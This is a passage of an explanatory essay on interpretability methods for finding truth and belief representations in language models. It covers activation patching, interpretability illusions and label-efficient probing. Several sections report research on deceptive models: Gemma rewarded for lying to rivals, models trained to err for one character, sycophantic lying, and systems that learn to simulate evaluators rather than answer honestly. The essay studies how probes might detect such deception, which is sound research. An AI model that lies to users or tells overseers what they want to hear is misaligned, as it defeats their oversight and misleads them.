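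If we knew the truth direction in one model, we could use such a translation to carry it over to another without labelling any of the second model's activations. But we would still need labels for the first model, and if we had mistaken a rival direction for truth there, the method would carry over the rival just as accurately. The method would also be least reliable where the second model encodes facts that the first does not, because the two patterns would differ there.

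Precision is also a concern. In the main tests of Jha and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the real one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. That is close enough to find the right text among thousands, but it may not be enough to separate truth from a feature such as popular belief, which agrees with truth on most texts.

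## Can a feature's causal role single it out?

A feature's causal role can rule out other candidates that the network computes but never uses. When several candidates influence the output, causal role cannot single out one of them, and a careless experiment can make an unused feature look important.

The searches described so far examine activations without changing them, so they can find a feature that has no effect on what the model writes, such as the XOR of "Alice" and "not" in Llama-2-13B, for which the model has no obvious use. If the concept we are looking for guides the model's output, we could test each candidate by changing it and seeing what happens to the output.

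### How does an intervention work?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the usual method, activation patching, with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

1. Run the model on this sentence and store the activation of one component, such as a layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the component's activation with the stored one.
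3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. To test a single feature, researchers replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. Let d be a direction of length 1, s the stored activation, and h the activation in the second run:

new activation = h + [d · (s − h)] d

The number in square brackets is the distance between the two activations along d. The formula moves h that far along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged.

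In the report's first table of invented activations, "Is Paris in France? Yes" has the activation (3, −1) and "Is Dortmund in Greece? Yes" has (−3, 1). Their difference is (6, −2), whose part along the truth direction (1, 1) is (2, 2). Patching truth from the Paris text into the Dortmund text adds (2, 2) to the Dortmund activation. The result is (−1, 3), the activation of the right answer, "Is Dortmund in Greece? No". If later layers use this direction to judge answers, the model should now treat the wrong answer as right. If the output stays the same, the later layers don't use the feature, at least for this text.

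We know more about a neural network than its structure, because we have the weights and can change an activation and rerun the rest of the computation. Russell had no such experiment, so Newman could object that "causally continuous" either named an unknown relation or went beyond structure. In a network, "changing this feature changes the output" is a claim about a definite relation, and it can be false. A condition on causal role is therefore not trivial in Newman's sense, although several features may still meet it.

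### What must a belief do?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists causal role as one of four conditions a representation should meet to count as a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Requirement | What it relies on besides structure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The feature matches the truth on statements about which the model should have true beliefs | Known answers |
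| Coherence | The feature respects logic or probability, covers compound statements and survives rephrasing | Only our knowledge of what the sentences mean |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the feature works for every subject | An assumption about the form of the feature |
| Use | The model relies on the feature, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write | The network's causal relations |

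Coherence is the structural condition, because it concerns only how the labels of different statements fit together. Uniformity restricts the form of the feature, much as linearity does. Accuracy connects the feature to the facts, and use connects it to the model's output, both of which are definite things outside the pattern.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of the four criteria is enough alone. Many features other than truth are coherent, including "most Westerners believe this". Accuracy has to be tested on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and on those statements truth coincides with "true and easy to verify online". Truth also seems to lie along different directions even for closely related kinds of statement, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

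Accuracy, coherence and uniformity together would not exclude a feature that represents what most Westerners believe either. Such a feature is right about settled facts, fairly coherent, and could lie along the same direction for every subject. The condition on use would have to exclude it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a model uses such a feature by asking it whether statements were true and shifting its activations from the supposed "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse. Systematically worse answers are evidence that the model was using the feature. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a less direct test, in which the prompt states that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that uses the feature as a belief should recommend the newspaper. This test is more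 demanding, because a feature that only controlled the words "true" and "false" would fail it.

For most texts, however, we don't know how a change in the model's beliefs should change what it writes. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" a more likely next word than "are", but a belief has no such fixed effect. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a general improvement in performance when beliefs become more accurate. Measuring that improvement requires knowing what task the model is performing.

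### When does a system exploit a correspondence?

Some philosophers hold that a map, or a pattern in the brain, represents something partly by sharing its structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman for the worry that such correspondences are too easy to find. The usual answer is that the system must also exploit the correspondence. For example, each place cell in a rat's brain is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. On this view, the cells represent the rat's surroundings because the rat uses their pattern to find its way.

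Williams divides exploitation into two requirements. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and we could match their shades to almost anything, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the particular thing outside the system. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

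Work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) suggests that language models can meet the requirement on processing. They found a list of numbers that a model adds to an activation when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same numbers in a run about China led the model to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so it captures only part of the mechanism.

Only the requirement on success could separate a feature from its rivals. A model's arrangement of countries and cities might match the facts about capitals, or it might match how often people mention the names together. The two patterns probably differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit each pattern more closely in turn and comparing how much the model's performance improves. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran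 half of such a test. When they moved activations away from a city's real coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. They did not test patterns of word use.

The result of the full test would depend on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed, "Warsaw" would be false but still the most likely next word. Williams uses the model's training history to decide whether the standard is truth or likelihood. A model trained only to predict text succeeds with "Warsaw", while one trained further on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness succeeds with "Kraków". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise argues that training on human feedback can give a model the causal and historical relations to the world that its internal states need in order to have meaning.

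The network's training history adds information that experiments on the finished network could not provide. But it does not clearly favour truth over human opinion. Raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, so if none of them had heard about Kraków, they too would have rewarded "Warsaw".

### How many explanations pass a causal test?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether causal evidence leads to a unique explanation in networks small enough for them to check very many candidates. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned to compute the XOR of its inputs, A and B. There are several ways to do this in simpler steps:

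- Work out "A or B" and "not both", then check that both of these hold.
- Work out "A without B" and "B without A", then check that at least one of these holds.

Interventions can test whether a group of neurons carries out one of these steps. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we replace the value of "A or B" with its value from a run in which both inputs are 1. The value changes from 0 to 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should change to 1. If we replace the value of "A without B" instead, the output should stay the same, because that value is 0 in both runs. Researchers replace the activations of the chosen neurons in the same way and measure how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

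Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the XOR network and found that both could be located in its neurons with perfect accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting each neuron as a logical step. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

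Larger networks had more explanations:

| Type of explanation | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first, then its location | 8 | 3,700 |
| Part of the network first, then its interpretation | 38 | 910,000 |

Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation of the first type, and none had exactly one of the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions reduced it no further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

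Some of the explanations in these counts place the same algorithm in different neurons, and that difference matters less than a disagreement about what the network computes. The networks are also tiny compared with language models. But the XOR network shows that interventions can support two different algorithms equally well, even when researchers can inspect every neuron.

Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique. Several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. If we want a single explanation, they think current tests are too weak to single one out, and preferring the simplest candidate did not do so in their experiments. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence and requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a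 causal reason for any part it leaves out.

The practical view suits an engineer who only needs the network to behave well on known tasks, but it is less useful to someone who wants to read a model's beliefs, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results on the next one.

### What if any mapping is allowed?

The number of explanations also depends on which translations we allow from activations to the steps of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common language for interpretability research, in which an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two correspond under such a translation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the translation. It usually rotates the activation space so that each step of the algorithm has its own coordinates, but the definition of explanation above does not require a rotation.

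Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition becomes empty if the translation may be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
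- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the usual type of language model, when the starting weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

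The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. Each input leaves its own trace, so a complicated enough translation can identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm would have at each step. Every output is reachable, so the translation can also turn an altered value into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The interventions are real, but they succeed because the translation has so much freedom. Newman's proof has a similar step, in which he carries a pattern from a map to a collection of objects.

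The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They compared language models from the Pythia family with an algorithm that looks at the order of the names. A flexible translation between model and algorithm reached 100% accuracy even when the model's weights were random. Such a model has learned nothing about names or English, so the match cannot be evidence that it has learned the algorithm.

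Two other results show how to keep the method informative. The flexible translation failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the match roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task and came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear translation may learn part of the task.

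### Can an intervention create the effect it finds?

Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention along a single direction can also mislead. They built a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, so it has no influence on the output. The second is dormant, which means that it could influence the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

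Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The output is normally 1, and the two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

| What we patch | New activation | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |

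Patching along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as patching the third neuron, although the network never sends information along that direction. The disconnected neuron differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to the dormant neuron. Judging by the output, the patch seems to have found the network's representation of x.

Makelov and colleagues point out that even this distinction depends on the choice of axes. A suitable rotation of the hidden layer would put the misleading direction in the place of the third neuron. In a real network, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, which is a reason to prefer the original description.

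They then found the same effect in GPT-2 on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the model no longer has a preference on average.

| Location in GPT-2 | Patch along the learned direction | Same, without the disconnected part | Patch of the whole activation |
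|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one block of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| The running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the block lost most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence anything later was removed. Replacing the block's whole activation even strengthened the model's preference slightly. The direction in the running total, which later components read from, passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching can work, but that a change in the output is not enough evidence.

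In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found by DAS remains useful because it lets us predict and manipulate the model.

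The two sides have partly different aims. A dormant pathway is good enough for someone who wants to steer a model. But someone who wants to know what the model relied on when it wrote a text needs a pathway that was active at the time, however well a dormant one works during an intervention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a result in *Whose Effect Is It?* that explains why searches tend to find such directions. If we divide an activation into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-neuron network, the sum is exact (4 + 4 − 4 = 4). One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

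A method that rewards large effects will search for such a part. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, the most effective direction in the three-neuron network moves the output about 2.1 times as far as the whole activation does. It would therefore score better than the third neuron, which alone produces the network's output. In a test with film reviews on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned by DAS moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to reach a target effect instead of the largest possible one, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. DAS also found directions that changed the output at places inside the networks where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

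Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. This check would have exposed the direction inside the GPT-2 block. But it measures only the size of an effect, as they acknowledge. The direction (1, 1, 0) would pass because its effect equals that of the whole activation.

### Can causal role separate truth from a speaker's belief?

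Careful interventions can rule out some rivals to truth. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a 2026 study by Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The combination of an inserted word and the final answer may be similar. It satisfies contrast-consistent search perfectly, but it fails the condition on use if no later layer uses it.

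The beliefs of a simulated speaker are harder to remove because a model needs them to write what that speaker would say. Suppose that a model represents both whether a statement is true and whether Alice believes it. We let it continue either an encyclopedia article or a letter from Alice, and reverse one feature at a time:

| Text and mechanism | Reverse truth | Reverse Alice's belief |
|---|---|---|
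| Encyclopedia article | Output changes | No change |
| Alice's letter, if the model stores her belief separately | No change | Output changes |
| Alice's letter, if the model derives her belief from the truth | Output changes | Output changes |

The last row is based on Williams's suggestion that a model writing like someone who knows little geography might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from them.

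An experiment that used only Alice's letters could pick out the feature for her beliefs instead of the one for truth, or fail to distinguish them. Experiments on many kinds of text would distinguish them better, because Alice's beliefs should matter only when she is writing or someone is describing her views. Causal role therefore separates some features that can't be separated by logic alone, since Alice's beliefs may be perfectly consistent.

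This works because Alice wrote only a few of the texts. Popular belief could influence nearly all of them, including encyclopedia articles, because people generally write what they believe. In the earlier example, popular belief and truth agreed on 90 of 100 statements. If a model always based its output on popular belief, reversing that feature would change what it wrote about all 100, while reversing a separate truth feature might change nothing. The intervention would correctly identify the feature the model uses, but we would be wrong to call it truth. We could discover the mistake by checking whether the feature improves the model's answers on the ten statements where popular belief and truth differ, but we would need to know the right answers to do so.

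The same problem arises for a model trained to answer as a helpful assistant. The assistant is another speaker whose words the model has to produce, and a feature representing what the assistant would say it believes could drive the output in almost every conversation. If the model also represents that some of these beliefs are false, the more influential feature is the wrong one for detecting deception.

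## How far do a few labelled examples go?

A few labelled examples can pick the right feature out of a short list if the candidates classify those examples differently. But people can reliably label only questions they can answer, and when the feature sought is truth, the strongest competing candidates often match it on those questions.

A label is an anchor, which is information from outside the structure that ties a specification to particular things. It has the same role as the one relation that Newman said Russell had to know directly.

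### How many labels does it take to choose?

Take the eight consistent labellings of the statements about Paris, Dortmund and Vienna. Learning that "Paris is in France" is true removes the four labellings in which it is false. A label for the Dortmund statement leaves two, and a label for the Vienna statement leaves one. No smaller number of labels could always do this. Each label has two possible values, so n labels can come out in 2ⁿ ways, and we need at least one outcome for each of the K candidates:

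2ⁿ ≥ K, or n ≥ log₂ K

By this count, 20 labels could be enough to choose among a million candidates in the best case, where every label removes half of the remaining candidates. Suppose instead that one of eight features is correct on every question, while each of the other seven is wrong on just one question, a different one for each feature. Each label then removes at most one feature, so we need seven labels rather than three.

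Labels also save work only if something else has already shortened the list of candidates. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 independent yes-or-no questions, and each label halves the number that remain. To choose among all of them, we would have to label all 600 questions, and the search would have contributed nothing.

Researchers rarely know in advance which questions will distinguish the candidates, so they may have to label questions at random. If a rival disagrees with the truth on a share ε of the questions, the chance that n random labels all fail to rule it out is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the earlier example, popular belief differed from truth on 10 of 100 statements, so ruling it out with 99% probability would take 44 correct labels. If it differed on only one statement in a hundred, that would take about 460.

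A rival unrelated to the intended concept is much easier to rule out, since it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels. Labels would therefore help identify the preference for poems that mention the sun, which Wen and colleagues' unsupervised method could not find. Ten labelled pairs of poems would rule out nearly every unrelated standard of taste.

Published tests of unsupervised probes often use labels to decide which end of a direction means "true". This takes very little information, but one label is enough only if the probe is perfect. If the probe is right 75% of the time, relying on a single label gives the wrong end 25% of the time. Choosing the end that matches most of eleven labels reduces that error rate to about 3%.

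### What if the candidates agree on every label?

If two features give the same answer to a question, labelling that question rules out both or neither. If they agree on every question that people can answer, ε is zero for the labelled questions, and the chance of failing to rule out the rival is 1 however many labels we collect.

The two components in the story of the guarded diamond are such a pair. Christiano and colleagues call the honest component the "direct translator" and the one that imitates people's judgements the "human simulator".

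The translator and the simulator have the same loss on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens and label it correctly. Developers who train on these cases hope that the component will stay honest when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in the labels prevents training from producing the simulator, though they do not argue that it would.

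Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version. They consider a system that answers questions and an evaluator who rewards the answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
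- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

Their example is an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, one system could learn to predict whether code is correct, and another could learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

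The second result assumes that training doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well on the training cases. In practice, training does favour some, such as those that rely on salient features. So the theorem shows that correct labels can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong.

### An experiment with two indistinguishable labels

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced this ambiguity in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls complete agreement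 between two possible labels perfect aliasing.

Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random text whose bit is 1 than to a random text whose bit is 0. Guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. Since the model should give rivals the opposite of the true bit, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on correct labels from both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit.

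A linear probe could still read the bit perfectly, but someone with labels only from allies might have concluded from the score of 0.006 that the model had stopped representing the truth. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

The added labels did not identify truth in general either. The prompt in the first game states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The direction from the first game did worse than chance on this version, with an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained model. New probes trained on the second version reached 1.000.

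Small differences in training can determine which feature a probe finds. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B various written instructions to deceive rivals and trained a probe on the ally conversations under each. When tested under one instruction, the probe trained under it and a probe trained under a different instruction both classified new ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986. Testing on more ally conversations would not have revealed this difference.

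### Models trained to err for one character

An earlier study had a more encouraging result with labels that left the same ambiguity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, the error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

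Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. On Alice's questions, the model's output matches the right answer, so the labels fit a probe that follows either one. The floor for comparison was the average AUROC of 0.53 that a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels achieved on his hard questions. The ceiling was the 0.87 that a probe trained on correct labels achieved on Alice's hard questions. The best supervised probe, which used contrast pairs, reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap.

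The labels did not determine this result, so something else in the method or the models must have favoured it. One such factor was the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer in which a probe did nearly as well on its own task as in the best layer. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Jayabahu's probes trained on allies likewise read the true bit well at earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

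The study also tested whether unsupervised methods benefit from unlabelled hard questions. These are the shares of the gap that they closed:

| Training questions | CCS | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions | 54% | 54% |
| All questions, from both characters | 15% | 36% |

More data made both CCS and PCA worse, even though being able to use unlabelled data should have been their advantage. This may be because the full data set contains a new rival, since the names "Alice" and "Bob" can combine with the final answer just as "Banana" and "Shed" did. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the main strength of CCS and PCA was that they rarely followed the model's output, and suggested building a supervised method with the same tendency.

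The unsupervised methods were also fragile. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS closed after training on easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%. The models were also artificial, since they had learned to err through small changes to their weights after ordinary training. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best probe closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% with the small changes. A model that had learned to deceive in some other way might be harder to probe.

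### Do truth probes carry over to harder questions?

Later tests give mixed results, depending on how the hard questions differ from the easy ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes probes trained on simple factual statements that also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although the "or" statements were harder on several topics.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on easier statements transferred poorly to ones that required the model to keep track of intermediate results. One of their easier tasks used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can judge by checking each city separately. A probe trained on these had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did represent whether they were true, but mostly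 along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

Difficulty is not the only obstacle. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, worked with Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but not in two further tests:

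- In sycophantic lying, the model gave up its original answer to a science or maths question to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
- In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers then counted a true statement as the lie, because the user expected a false one.

The AUROC in both tests was only about 0.55. In the second test, a probe that followed the truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would have scored near 1, so the probes followed neither consistently.

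A probe trained on labels from all the data sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has general truth directions that narrower training fails to find. This is plausible, but finding those directions required labels from the situations where the narrower probes failed. The necessary labels may also change with the model's training. Before the model was trained as a chat assistant, probes for four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.62 afterwards.

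### Do easy labels help against a more salient rival?

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared easy labels, unsupervised methods and combinations of the two on data with strong rivals. The labelled easy set asked which of two numbers is larger. The hard sets had no labels during training, but the researchers kept the right answers for testing and used them to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes. They tested these approaches, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B:

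- Prompting asked the model directly, or in a bootstrapped version showed it examples with its own earlier answers and repeated this over several rounds.
- CCS and PCA used only the unlabelled hard questions.
- The easy-to-hard probe learned only from the number comparisons.
- A mixed method minimized a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and the supervised loss on the easy ones.
- Ensembles added up the scores of many directions, either random ones or the leading directions from PCA, usually 128 or 256 of them.

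The idea behind ensembles is that truth may be among the salient features even if it isn't the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues weighted the directions in two ways. The first used consensus. It kept a direction as it was if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and reversed it otherwise. The second used the easy labels and gave each direction a weight proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons counted about 20 times (e³) as much as one with 0.6.

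The first test used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and the task was to pick the better one. The researchers then added a cue to one solution in each pair at random. When the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three cues. Cluster normalization, which had worked against inserted words, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA when the cue was the professor's opinion.

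Two other tests used rivals that occur naturally. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, a statement's correctness is unrelated to its political leaning. In Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments, a comment can be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. The prompt stated which property the method should find. The methods did well when the target was political leaning or toxicity, but when it was factual correctness or sexual explicitness, most of them still followed political leaning or toxicity.

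The last test, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. The researchers measured how much of the total variance in scores came from differences among the maths scores. This share is 50% if the scores for maths and opinions are distributed alike, and approaches 100% if the opinions cluster in the middle. No unsupervised, easy-label or combined method reached 60%. In their online summary, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain that some methods had learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

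| Method | Found correctness, not political leaning? | Found explicitness, not toxicity? | Clearly less confident about opinions than maths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS or PCA | no | no | no |
| Easy labels alone | no | no | no |
| CCS loss mixed with easy labels | no | no | no |
| Ensemble of random directions | no | no | no |
| Ensemble of PCA directions | yes | no | no |
| Bootstrapped prompting | no | yes | no |

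Ensembles of PCA directions helped with one natural rival but not the other, and the mixed loss helped with neither. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both ideas sometimes improve on the older methods, but not reliably. Easy labels had one clear advantage, because an imbalance between right and wrong answers in the hard set can't affect a probe that learns only from the easy set. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on only correct maths solutions than when trained on balanced sets. Surprisingly, they did at least as well with only incorrect solutions, although centring should have removed the truth feature in both cases.

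### Why the mixed loss can still find a rival

The mixed loss looks like the ideal case from the start of this section. The unlabelled questions supply candidates, and the easy labels choose among them. A small invented example shows how it can fail. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for truth and one for the professor's opinion. In the hard questions, both take the values 1 and −1 and flip within each contrast pair. The easy questions mention no professor, so the second coordinate is always 0 there. Compare three probes:

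| Weights on truth and opinion | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | all correct | follows truth |
| (0, 1) | score of 0 for everything | follows the professor |
| (1, 3) | all correct | follows the professor |

The easy labels rule out the second probe, which is about the professor alone, but not the third, whose scores on the easy questions are exactly those of the first. On the hard questions, the third probe's scores are 4, 2, −2 or −4, and their sign always matches the professor's opinion. They are opposite within each pair and further from zero than the first probe's scores. If we multiply the weights of the first and third probes by the same large number, both have almost no loss of either kind, and the CCS loss is slightly lower for the third, which is the wrong one.

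Weighting the directions in an ensemble by how well they fit easy labels has the same weakness, because a direction that mixes truth with the professor's opinion would get full weight. Consensus doesn't remove the problem either, since many directions may be partly mixed with the same rival concept.

One labelled hard question on which the professor is wrong would expose the third probe. People can find such questions in school maths, and they can find false statements from both political sides. Farquhar and colleagues accept that supervision is probably feasible in many ordinary situations and a good place to start. But they warn that the agents a powerful model simulates may disagree about important predictions, and that people may not be able to supply enough facts to tell these agents apart.
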